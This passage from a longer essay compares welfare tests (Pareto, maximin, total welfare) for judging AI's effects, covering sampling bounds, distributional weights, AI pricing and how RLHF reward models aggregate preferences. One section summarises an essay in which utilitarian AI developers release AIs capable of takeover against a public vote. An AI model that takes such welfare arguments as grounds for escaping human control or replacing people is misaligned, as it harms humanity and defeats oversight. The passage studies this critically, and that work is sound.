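A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody has tested. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but only a proof could establish it for all even numbers. Similarly, a programmer might prove that a scheduling system never gives anyone a shift longer than eight hours, however many people it schedules.

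Such a proof establishes only the stated property, and only if the real system matches the programmer's description. A worker whose shifts never exceed eight hours could still lose pay or get shifts that make it impossible to look after her children. To prove that the system leaves nobody worse off, the programmer would need a mathematical description of each person's welfare and of their life without the system. Collecting that information would involve the same problems of measurement and missing people as any survey.

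## The maximin test: how the worst off fare

The best-known defence of judging a society by its worst-off members is in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined free and rational people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or strength, or even what they would want from life. Because nobody could design the principles to suit themselves, Rawls thought that whatever the group agreed on would be fair.

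He argued that they would not choose to maximise total welfare, because each of them might turn out to be one of the people who lose so that the total can be larger. None of them would have a reason to accept a lasting loss for that. They would instead choose two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic rights. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit everyone, and in particular the least advantaged. Philosophers call this requirement the difference principle. It favours giving two people 6 and 20 over giving them 5 each, because the poorer person has 6 instead of 5.

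Rawls also appealed to reciprocity. Nobody deserves the talents or the social position they were born with, yet everyone's well-being depends on other people's cooperation. Lucky people can fairly expect that cooperation only on terms that improve the lives of the less lucky.

Rawls meant these principles for the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, markets and property system. He measured people's advantages by primary goods, which are things anyone would want whatever their plans, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Applying maximin to a single chatbot, or to people's happiness, therefore goes well beyond what he defended. AI as a whole is a better fit, because it could change who owns wealth and who can find work. But if AI raised the incomes of the poorest while taking away their freedom of speech, it would pass a maximin test on income and still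 violate his first principle.

### Extreme caution and tiny gains

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975) accepts the idea of choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, which the economist Harsanyi had used himself in the 1950s, but denies that rational people would choose by looking only at the worst case. Suppose a woman in New York can have a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but has to fly to Chicago to take it. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires her to stay, however safe flying is and however much she wants the other job, and by the same reasoning she should never cross a street.

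Harsanyi thought a person choosing under uncertainty should weigh each outcome by its probability. If people behind the veil reason this way and give themselves an equal chance of being anyone, they will choose the society with the highest average welfare. In the five-person example, they would choose S (1, 6, 9, 12, 15), which has an average of 8.6, and accept a one-in-five chance of having only 1. People who followed maximin would choose M (4, 5, 6, 6, 8), where the worst they could have is 4.

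His other objection is that maximin lets a tiny gain for one person outweigh huge gains for others. Suppose two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy and would recover completely with the drug. The other is dying of cancer, and the drug would give him a few more months. Under the difference principle, as Harsanyi reads it, the doctor has to treat the man with cancer because he is worse off. The principle would also require a society to pay for a very expensive treatment that slightly helped one severely disabled person, no matter how many others had to give up higher education to fund it.

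Harsanyi reports that Rawls knew about such implications and accepted them because he believed we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi replies that refusing someone a drug is not the same as using him. If it were, refusing the drug to the patient who would recover completely would be an even worse way of using someone.

### Replies to the criticism

The antibiotic example is weaker than it looks, because the principle applies to basic institutions, not to a doctor's choice between two patients. A rich man with cancer may also have more primary goods than a poor man without it. But limiting the principle to institutions doesn't remove the problem, because institutions include health services and schools, which have to decide how much to spend on people who can benefit only slightly.

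Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguished maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and gave reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. If those reasons succeed, the example of the two jobs is irrelevant, since someone can take sensible risks with her own life and still think that a society should give priority to its poorest members. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi started from different moral ideals, and that neither made a technical mistake. On this account, Rawls left out probabilities to express reciprocity and autonomy, while Harsanyi used equal probabilities to treat everyone's welfare impersonally. If so, an assessor can't choose between the tests using decision theory alone.

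Leximin doesn't answer the objection about tiny gains, because it differs from maximin only when the worst off fare equally well under both options. If the worst-off person gains slightly and a million others lose nearly everything they have above her level, the change still counts as an improvement under leximin. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes the underlying assumption as a willingness to transfer welfare from better-off to worse-off people however much is lost in the transfer.

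A more direct answer is to give priority to the worse off without making it absolute, a view associated with Parfit. Gains then count for more the worse off a person is, but large enough gains to others can still outweigh them. One way to do this is to replace the ordinary average with a power mean,

M_p(x) = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p)/n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, this measure equals the average. As p falls, low levels of welfare matter more. The measure approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the minimum as p falls without limit. The table applies it to the five-person example.

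| Outcome | Average (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 2 |
| P: 2, 4, 6, 8, 13 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| M: 4, 5, 6, 6, 8 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| S: 1, 6, 9, 12, 15 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 1 |

With moderate priority, S still ranks first, although M rises from last place to second. With stronger priority, M comes first and S last, as under leximin. This seems the best reply to Harsanyi, but someone has to choose p, and that choice can determine which outcome ranks first. Unlike maximin, a power mean also requires comparing the sizes of people's gains and losses.

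### The worst off are not always the most harmed

Suppose AI changes the welfare of two people from (2, 9) to (8, 3). The minimum rises from 2 to 3, so the change passes the maximin test. The second person loses 6 and becomes the worst off, but she is better off than the first person was before. Total welfare stays at 11. Leximin and every power mean with p below 1 also favour the change, because they ignore who has which level.

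Someone who cares about harm will probably object that the second person has lost two thirds of her welfare. A defender of Rawls could answer that she had no special claim to her earlier welfare of 9. Rawls called the position behind the veil "the appropriate initial status quo", so on his view the distribution before AI doesn't set the standard of fairness. This answer is reasonable if the earlier distribution was unjust, but less convincing if she planned her life around what she had, or if a company had promised her that AI would not hurt her.

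An assessor can measure losses separately. Diaz describes a score, used in research on search engines, that adds up the gains over a baseline, subtracts the losses multiplied by 1 + α, and divides the result by the number of cases. With α = 0, the change from (2, 9) to (8, 3) scores zero because the gain and loss cancel out. With α = 1, losses count double and the score is (6 − 12)/2 = −3, so the change fails on this measure even though it passes the maximin test by raising the minimum from 2 to 3.

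The position of the worst off is also often easier to measure than the harm to the people who lose most. As with the job coach, an experiment can compare the lowest levels with and without AI, but it can't show exactly how much any one person lost.

### Persons or groups

An assessor also has to decide whether "the worst off" means a person or a group. Harsanyi took the minimum over individuals. Rawls usually compared representative members of social positions, such as unskilled workers. Machine learning researchers often score each group by its members' average, as *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) does. A group's average can hide how badly its poorest member fares, as in this example with two people in each group.

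| Group | Welfare before AI | Average | Welfare with AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 2, 10 | 6 | 1, 13 | 7 |
| Manual workers | 5, 5 | 5 | 6, 6 | 6 |

AI passes the test for groups, since the lowest group average rises from 5 to 6, but fails it for individuals because the lowest individual level falls from 2 to 1. The poorest person is an office worker in the group that appears to be better off.

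The size of the groups therefore determines what the test measures. If the whole population is one group, the welfare of the worst-off group is the average for everyone, and the test is the same as total welfare. If every person is a separate group, the test is maximin. Dividing a group can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, because at least one part must have an average no higher than the whole. A company can more easily hide a bad result if it reports only on a few large groups.

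Small groups can have low measured averages by chance. Suppose AI leaves 1,000 groups with the same average welfare of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 within each group, and a survey covers 100 people from each. The lowest of the 1,000 measured averages will typically be about 47, and an assessor who concluded that the group with that average was disadvantaged would be mistaking chance for a real difference.

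### Finding the worst off

The rule of three also shows how hard it is to find the worst off. If they make up 1 in 100,000 people, an assessor needs a random sample of about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10 per cent chance.

Meeting one member isn't enough to measure how the group is doing. To interview 100 members, an assessor would need a random sample of about 10 million people. With a list of members, she could interview 100 of them directly, but many of the people who are hardest to find, such as those without homes, appear on no list.

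Diaz points out that the difference principle concerns a single worst case, so it is not a statistical idea like an average, which can readily be estimated from samples. An assessor can't establish the exact minimum without further assumptions unless she examines nearly everyone. She can measure something close to it, such as the average welfare of the poorest 1 per cent, or the level that 99 per cent of people exceed. With a random sample of 1,000, she can be 95 per cent confident that the poorest person in it is among the poorest 0.3 per cent of the population. But any of these measures can improve while the poorest person gets worse off, so an assessor who uses one should say which share of the population it covers.

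### How many people to sample from known groups

The task is much easier if the assessor knows the groups and can sample from each. Cousins gives a bound for measures of harm, which he calls "malfare". Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1, there are g groups, and researchers sample m people from each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the overall measure is no more than

√(ln(2g/δ)/(2m)).

The bound on the error is the same whether the measure is the average harm, the harm to the worst-off group or something in between, because none of these measures can be off by more than the largest error in any group's average. To be 95 per cent confident of an error no larger than 0.05, researchers need about 1,060 people from each group if there are five groups, and about 2,120 from each if there are 1,000.

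Some measures of welfare lack this property. Cousins considers two groups, one in which everyone has welfare 1 and a second in which each person has welfare 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The lowest group average is p, and the geometric mean of the two averages is √p. If researchers sample the second group and find only zeros, they can't tell whether p is zero or small.

Estimating the lowest average to within 0.01 requires distinguishing p = 0 from p = 0.02, which takes a sample of about 150 people at 95 per cent confidence. Estimating the geometric mean just as precisely requires distinguishing p = 0 from p = 0.0004, because the square root of 0.0004 is 0.02. That takes about 7,500 people. If the second group is a fifth of the population and the measure weights it by its share, √p becomes p^(1/5), and the required sample rises to more than 900 million. As the weight shrinks further,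 the required sample grows without limit.

The geometric mean may be a fairer compromise, but it can be much harder to estimate than the average or the minimum when a group's welfare is close to zero. This is a problem for anyone who prefers moderate priority to maximin. Cousins recommends measuring harm where possible, which avoids the problem but changes the trade-off between groups' interests.

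Small groups also cause problems when developers try to improve results for the worst off. Cousins trained programs to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, putting increasing weight on the racial groups with the worst predictions. Accuracy generally improved for those groups, including Native Americans, who were less than 1 per cent of the data. But the programs performed better on the data used to train them than on new data, and this gap generally grew as Cousins gave the worst groups more weight. An assessor should therefore measure the worst-off group's results on people whose data the developers did not use.

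Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) reach a more encouraging result in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* for AI systems that learn from people's preferences. Several known parties compare pairs of possible answers, and the system has to learn one way of answering that serves them all. They prove the same bound on the error whether the aim is to maximise the parties' average welfare or the welfare of the worst-off party. The error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons from the party that provides the fewest, so halving the error requires quadrupling that number.

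The result requires data that identify which party made each comparison. The parties' preferences must also depend on a small set of shared features, and the comparisons must cover the kinds of answer that the best system would give. The best system may differ between the two aims, so the same formula can produce different numbers. Zhong and colleagues also obtain this rate for the geometric mean, but they assume that every party's welfare stays above a fixed positive level, which rules out the cases near zero where the geometric mean is hard to estimate. Each party may also be a large group, and the result guarantees nothing for the group's worst-off member.

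### Searching every combination of traits

An assessor who doesn't know which group is worst off could try checking all of them. Checking one trait at a time isn't enough. Suppose these four groups are the same size:

| Age | Office workers | Manual workers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 40 and over | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every age group and every type of worker averages 5, but young manual workers and older office workers have only 2. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) call this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one side.

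The number of groups triples with each yes-or-no trait added, because a group can require the trait, exclude it or ignore it. Twenty traits give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, groups. By the formula from Cousins, measuring all of them to within 0.05 would take only about 5,130 people from each, and one person can belong to many groups. But specifying all 20 traits divides the population into about a million cells, so a sample of a million people would have an average of one person in each, and many groups would be too small to measure.

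Even with enough data, finding the worst-off group can take too much computation. Any description of a group, such as "under 40 and a manual worker", is also a rule for predicting who will do badly, so finding a group with unusually bad results amounts to finding a simple rule that predicts bad results better than chance. Kearns and colleagues proved that the two problems are equally hard in general. Computer scientists know of no method that finds such a rule quickly in every case, even when the rule is quite simple, and they have good reasons to think that none exists.

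The proof concerns the hardest cases, and real data may be easier. Kearns and colleagues proposed using ordinary machine-learning software to search for a badly treated group, correcting the system, and searching again. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2019), they tested this method on four real datasets and found that it usually worked quickly and made results much fairer, with a modest loss of accuracy. Other researchers have developed ways to train a system to do as well as possible for the worst-off group on a given list, and Cousins shows that such training is computationally manageable under mild conditions.

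If one of these searches finds a group that is doing badly, and new data confirm it, the assessor has good evidence about where the worst off are. If the search finds nothing, it may have missed such a group. Kearns and colleagues also multiply each group's disadvantage by its share of the population, so a gap of 20 percentage points in a group of one in 1,000 counts as only 0.02 points. This prevents false alarms from tiny groups, but it also lets a system pass the audit while treating a very small group extremely badly, which a maximin test should detect.

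## The total-welfare test: adding up gains and losses

The total-welfare test counts a gain of a given size the same whoever receives it, so a small loss can't block a large benefit. The cancer cure that fails the Pareto test because a clinic owner loses money would pass this one, and few people would want to withhold it. The test also avoids Harsanyi's objection to maximin, because a tiny gain for the worst-off person can't outweigh huge losses to everyone else.

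### A measure and a moral theory

Total utilitarianism is a complete moral theory which holds that the right act is always the one that leads to the most welfare, counting every being that can feel, including any the act would bring into existence. An assessor can add up welfare without accepting this theory, just to find out whether one policy's gains to a stated group of existing people exceed its losses. She can report that AI raised the total and still oppose it because it violated somebody's rights.

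Some well-known problems with the total-welfare test affect only the theory. One is the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller and much happier one. This can't arise when an assessor adds up effects on a fixed group of people.

### Estimating the total

The total is usually the easiest of the three quantities to estimate, because the average of everyone's gains and losses equals the difference between two averages:

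(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/n) Σxᵢ − (1/n) Σbᵢ.

As with the job coach, an experiment can measure these on separate groups, so the assessor doesn't have to know who lost or find the worst-off person. She multiplies the average effect by the number of people to get the total. The margin of error for each average, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 2s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of people's results and n is the group's size.

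Estimating the average effect from a sample of users works badly for rare, very large effects. Suppose a health chatbot gives each user a benefit worth £10 but causes the death of one user in 100,000, which the assessor values at £2 million. The deaths cost an average of £20 per user, so the chatbot does more harm than good. In a trial with 10,000 users, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody dies and the chatbot appears to be worth £10 per user. If one user dies, it appears to cost an average of £190 per user. If users' results otherwise have a standard deviation of £500, measuring the average to within £5 would take about 40,000 users without the deaths, but about 6.4 million with them. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guide to appraising public spending and regulation, warns that confidence intervals often fail to capture such risks.

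Effects that take years are also hard to estimate, because a short experiment will miss them. Suppose AI costs a region £10 million a year for five years while workers retrain, then brings in £5 million a year for the next 25. A two-year study would find only losses. To add up the whole period, economists discount later amounts. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets a rate of 3.5 per cent a year for the first 30 years. At that rate, the gains are worth about £69 million today and the losses £45 million. At any rate above about 7 per cent, the losses would exceed the gains.

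The 3.5 per cent discount rate includes 0.5 points for people's preference for having things sooner and 1 point for the risk of catastrophe. The other 2 points reflect the expectation that people will be richer and so gain less from extra money. Because an extra year of life is worth no less to a richer person, the UK government leaves out these 2 points for effects on life and health and discounts them at 1.5 per cent. Someone who thinks everyone's welfare counts equally might also reject the 0.5 points, since they make a person's welfare count for less only because it comes later.

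### Turning money into welfare

Many assessors begin by measuring gains and losses in money, but a pound is usually worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose AI raises one person's income from £100,000 to £150,000 and halves another's from £2,000 to £1,000. Their combined income rises by £49,000. If welfare is the natural logarithm of income, the first person gains ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41 and the second loses ln(2) ≈ 0.69, so total welfare falls by about 0.29. Under this rule, a given percentage change in income counts the same at every income level, so the first person's income would have to double to make up for the second person's loss.

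Economists often use a more general formula, in which the welfare from income y is

u(y) = y^(1−η)/(1−η), or ln y when η = 1.

The number η determines how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. In the example, it also decides the verdict.

| η | Value of an extra pound at £2,000, compared with £100,000 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | rises |
| 0.5 | 7 times as much | rises |
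| 1 | 50 times as much | falls |
| 1.3 | 162 times as much | falls |

The verdict changes at about η = 0.88. The formula also assumes that everyone gets the same welfare from the same income, but a disabled person with high care costs, for example, gets less than someone without those costs.

Income misses other effects too. UK government guidance cites findings that unemployed people are less happy than people with jobs, even after accounting for their lower income. A sum based on income would therefore understate the harm if AI put people out of work. The same guidance offers an alternative measure, the WELLBY, which is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one year. An assessor can add up WELLBYs without converting money into welfare, but WELLBYs have the weaknesses of any survey measure.

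### Weights in government practice

Governments can allow for the different value of money by weighting gains and losses. The UK government gives this formula:

weight of a group = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3.

Before applying the weights, officials adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children. A group with half the national median income has a weight of about 2.46, and one with twice the median has a weight of about 0.41. Suppose an AI project brings the richer group £1 million and costs the poorer one £300,000. The net gain is £700,000 without weights, but with them there is a net loss of about £333,000. Officials who use weights have to show both figures so ministers can see how much the weights affect the result.

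These weights work best for small changes. In the earlier example, if each person's weight were based on their original income, with an exponent of 1, the 50 per cent gain and the 50 per cent loss would cancel out. The logarithms give a fall of 0.29, because each further pound the second person loses matters more to her as she gets poorer. An assessor should therefore calculate welfare before and after a large loss instead of multiplying the loss by a fixed weight.

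It can also be hard to tell who ends up with a benefit. If AI raises pay in a poor town, landlords may take part of the gain by raising rents. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers this kind of problem, where benefits pass from one market into others. The UK government also counts only a proposal's value to UK residents, so its method would need extending to check a promise to all of humanity.

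In November 2023, a revision of Circular A-4, the main US guidance on regulation, added the option of weights based on how much extra income is worth to different people (*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the revision in early 2025 and restored the 2003 version. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates the withdrawal to February, and Robinson dates it to January. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, Vought (2025) also replaced the 2023 guidance for federal programmes with the 1992 version.

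*Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many federal agencies could use weights, so the withdrawal doesn't show that they are impractical. US agencies have also moved away from adding up costs and benefits, with or without weights. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, report that the administration has told agencies to repeal or cut back rules according to whether a statute requires them, regardless of costs and benefits. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting certain emissions while it considered other methods. Without a money value, those benefits add nothing to a total in dollars, however large they are. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* explains that the agency thought the old figures suggested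 too much certainty.

People also disagree about which rules the method suits. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) presents an argument by Leiserson and Bryant of the Tax Law Center that tax and transfer rules should not have to go through the White House's cost-benefit analysis. An unweighted sum is limited here because it scores a $1,000 transfer between a rich person and a poor one as zero, whichever of them receives the money.

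### How economists apply the sum to AI

Korinek and Balwit propose judging AI systems by a social welfare function, which scores each possible choice by how good it is for society. The total-welfare test is one such function. Developers may find the idea natural because they already train AI systems to maximise a number. An AI system's score includes its externalities, meaning its effects on people who have not agreed to them and receive no compensation. These include lower wages for workers whom AI replaces and benefits to the public from a tool that speeds up scientific research. The aim is to count harmful externalities properly, not necessarily to eliminate them, so an AI system that puts some people out of work may still be worth having. Korinek and Balwit warn that a badly chosen function will cause harm even if the people who impose it mean well, and that a function based only on results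 may leave out other things that matter morally.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, use a weighted sum to work out what a socially minded company should charge for AI. In their model, one firm controls an AI that can do the same work as people in a particular occupation. A firm that wants only profit sets its price P above its marginal cost MC, the cost of supplying one more unit, so that

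(P − MC)/P = 1/ε,

where ε measures how strongly demand falls when the price rises. For a socially minded firm, they replace the 1 with a number M. If the firm gives weight μ to everyone's welfare, M falls to 1 − μ, because a lower price lets more people benefit from AI. Extra concern for poor households raises M if AI competes with poor workers and lowers it if AI competes with rich ones. A wish to avoid cutting anyone's wages also raises M.

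Lehr and Restrepo apply this to 525 US occupations, assuming that AI can do each job at half the cost of a worker. The profit-seeking firm at first charges about 32 per cent more than its costs. A firm that would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the whole economy charges only about 15 per cent more. Giving extra weight to poor households hardly changes this. It adds 0.1 percentage points to the markup on AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and subtracts one percentage point from the markup on AI that replaces the highest-paid.

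One reason is that the benefits of wider access grow with the amount of AI in use, while the harm to wages does not grow in proportion. Another is that low-paid workers don't all live in poor households. Cashiers' households are, on average, at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no earnings to lose. Even with weights ten times stronger, the markup for the lowest-paid jobs rises by only about one point.

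Lehr and Restrepo conclude that companies with considerable market power should price AI closer to cost, except possibly in the very short run. They therefore disagree with economists who want to tax AI to protect workers. (Restrepo belongs to Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) But in the model, workers in an automated occupation have to match the price of AI, so the lower price that is better for total welfare also cuts their pay more. Their pay immediately falls by about a third with the profit-seeking firm and by more than 40 per cent with the firm that cares about total welfare.

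The result also depends on how the model values their losses. Its weights, which come from the US tax system, make a dollar worth only about 1.6 times as much to the poorest households as to the richest. Under the British formula, that ratio would be right if the richest had just 42 per cent more income than the poorest. The weights also stay the same however much a household loses, so the model doesn't capture how each further cut in pay does more harm than the last. According to the paper, concerns about distribution and wages matter more if several companies compete to supply AI.

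### Losses to one person and gains to another

Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. A woman may sensibly have a painful operation now to be healthy later, because she is the one who will benefit. But if AI takes her job and makes other people's shopping cheaper, she bears the loss without getting the gain.

Converting money into welfare doesn't remove this problem. Suppose everyone earns £40,000 a year, and a change saves 100 million shoppers £1 a year each but cuts the incomes of 1,000 workers to £20,000. If welfare is the logarithm of income, the shoppers gain a total of about 2,500 units and the workers lose about 693. The change passes the test, even though no shopper would notice the saving and each worker has lost half her income.

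Defenders of the total-welfare test can reply that it does treat people as separate, because it counts each person once. Almost every large policy harms somebody, and a government that refused to accept a few large losses for the sake of many small gains would struggle to build roads. In this example, the shoppers could also pay the workers the £20 million they lost and keep £80 million, so the complaint may be that nobody has made them pay. This reply is good when the losses are financial but much weaker when they are deaths, which is why many people want limits on what the total can justify.

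### Utility monsters

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more welfare from any resource than people do. To maximise total welfare, we would have to give it everything, even if everyone else starved. Nozick thought this showed that utilitarianism was wrong.

For policies that affect only people, a simple reply is that no known person is like this. People generally benefit less from each extra pound as they become richer, so sharing usually raises the total. But AI systems that can feel might be different, because they could be cheap to copy and might experience much more in a given time than a person does. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such minds "super-beneficiaries".

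If AIs get 1,000 times as much welfare as people from the same resources, total welfare is highest when AIs receive everything. Giving priority to worse-off individuals may not protect humanity either, because creating many happy AIs could still add more value than is lost by replacing one person. Group prioritarianism instead gives priority to worse-off groups. It takes each group's total welfare, applies a function that flattens as welfare rises, and adds the results. If people and AIs are the two groups, the best division under this view gives people about 0.1 per cent of resources when the function is a square root and half when it is a logarithm.

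The answer therefore depends heavily on the choice of function and on how we define the groups. If every individual is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it favours AIs again. The view can also favour a comfortable member of a badly-off group over a miserable member of a well-off one.

An assessor who measures AI's effects only on people alive today avoids the problem, because her sum includes no AIs. But if AIs can feel, she needs a reason for leaving them out.

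### Utilitarians in AI companies

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that this problem could become a practical danger. It claims that many AI developers are utilitarians or lean that way, and that some might risk human extinction for the sake of a future full of happy AIs. In its example, the public votes to keep AI under human control, but utilitarian employees release AIs that can take over because they think following the vote would sacrifice too much future welfare. It calls utilitarian influence in the industry an "insider threat" and says the US government should block it once AI can do more of the work of developing AI.

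The AI Frontiers essay is right that total utilitarianism could recommend replacing people if AIs had enough welfare. Its evidence about what employees believe is much weaker. It relies partly on friendships, marriages and links to effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, but people with such links can hold many different views. It also cites Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally better than people, but this is one researcher's estimate, not a survey. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

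A utilitarian could also reply that the theory gives strong reasons for caution. Nobody knows whether AIs can feel, and if they can't, replacing people with them would destroy almost everything of value. Waiting a century to find out would sacrifice very little welfare compared with what is at stake in a future that might last millions of years. But this is only a reason to delay, and it wouldn't protect humanity if people later became confident that AIs were happier.

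AI Frontiers prefers Eigenism, which weights each person's welfare by how closely that person is connected to the decision-maker. This fits the way most parents care about their children, and it would give AI developers less reason to sacrifice humanity for unfamiliar minds. But it would also let developers give their friends and colleagues more weight than strangers, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to benefit everyone.

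## What the preference data used to train AI can reveal

Developers train chatbots partly on the choices of raters, who read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Each choice compares two outcomes for one person. This is one advantage over an experiment, which never shows how the same person would fare both with the AI and without it. An assessor might therefore hope that millions of such choices would show whether a model meets the Pareto, maximin or total-welfare test for the people it serves.

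### From choices to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first fits a reward model, a program that gives each response y a score r(y). The fit normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater picks y over z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 4 points higher wins 98 per cent of the time. The developer then trains the language model to give responses with high scores and penalises it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

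A reward model gives each response a single score, even if raters disagree about it. If 60 per cent of raters pick A over B, A's fitted score is about 0.4 higher than B's. The gap is the same whether 40 per cent of people really prefer B or everyone slightly prefers A and some chose carelessly. Fitting a reward model is therefore a way of combining people's preferences, much like a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which rule it resembles.

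If the reward model is free to give every response any score, it ranks them by Borda score, named after the 18th-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against responses drawn at random. The best-fitting rewards make each response's predicted win rate equal its actual one:

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

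Borda scores tend to favour responses that most people find acceptable over responses that divide them. They don't protect a small minority, though, so they resemble maximin only slightly. If there are three responses, one that 90 per cent of raters rank first and the other 10 per cent rank last always gets the highest score.

The scores also depend on which other responses the developer includes. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, and the developer adds a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B. A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. B now wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against its paraphrase, an average of 70 per cent. B therefore overtakes A, although nobody's opinion of either has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but someone has to decide how similar two responses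 must be to count as copies. Arrow's theorem implies that any rule for combining rankings will have some fault.

### When every rater prefers the other response

If every rater prefers one response to another, an unrestricted reward model gives the preferred response a higher score. Real reward models are restricted because they have to score responses that nobody has rated, using features that responses share. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a restricted model can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other.

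An extreme hypothetical example is a reward model that can only multiply a response's length by some number. Every rater prefers a two-paragraph answer to a one-paragraph answer, and prefers either to a ten-paragraph answer. The model can't fit all three comparisons. If it rewards length, it is badly wrong about the ten-paragraph answer, so the best fit penalises length and ranks one paragraph above two. Real reward models use many more features, but Halpern and colleagues note that later research found the same failure in richer models.

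If the raters' choices reflect their welfare, replacing the two-paragraph answer with the one-paragraph answer raises the reward but makes every rater worse off. A rise in reward during training is therefore not evidence of a Pareto improvement, or proof that anyone gained. An assessor would do better to look directly at the raters' choices.

### Choices hide how much people care

The choices are not enough for the total-welfare test, because they show which response a person prefers but not by how much. Here are two possible groups of 100 raters who always pick the response they like better:

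| Raters' preferences | Share who pick A | Total welfare from A minus total from B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 prefer A by 1, 40 prefer B by 10 | 60% | −340 |
| 60 prefer A by 10, 40 prefer B by 1 | 60% | +560 |

The data are identical, but B is better for the first group and A for the second.

Raters' mistakes give a little information about how strongly they prefer a response, since people make more mistakes when they hardly care. But the chance of picking the preferred response doesn't rise in proportion to the strength of the preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 1 raises it from 50 to 73 per cent, and a preference of 4 raises it only to 98 per cent. If a third of raters prefer A by 4 and the rest prefer B by 1, A wins about 51 per cent of the time, almost as if everyone were indifferent. Yet A's total welfare is higher by about 67 units for every 100 people. Halpern and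 colleagues explain that two populations can have exactly the same win rates but different total welfare, unless choice probabilities rise linearly with strength of preference.

Careless choices also make the Pareto test harder to apply. If A wins 73 per cent of the time, everyone may prefer A but carelessly pick B 27 per cent of the time. The same result could arise if 73 per cent of people strongly prefer A and 27 per cent strongly prefer B. Switching from B to A would pass the Pareto test in the first case but fail it in the second, because more than a quarter of people would get an answer they like much less.

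Before fitting the reward model, many developers record only which response the majority chose, so a 51 per cent majority counts the same as a unanimous vote.

### How much welfare training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose. They assume that each person's utility from a response lies between 0 and 1, and that a person picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. With a distortion of 2, people could get as little as half the average utility they could have had.

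If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many raters there are. When the model is free to move as far from its earlier behaviour as training takes it, RLHF's distortion is at most D².

| β | Chance of picking the better response when the gap is 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper limit for RLHF (D²) |
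|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
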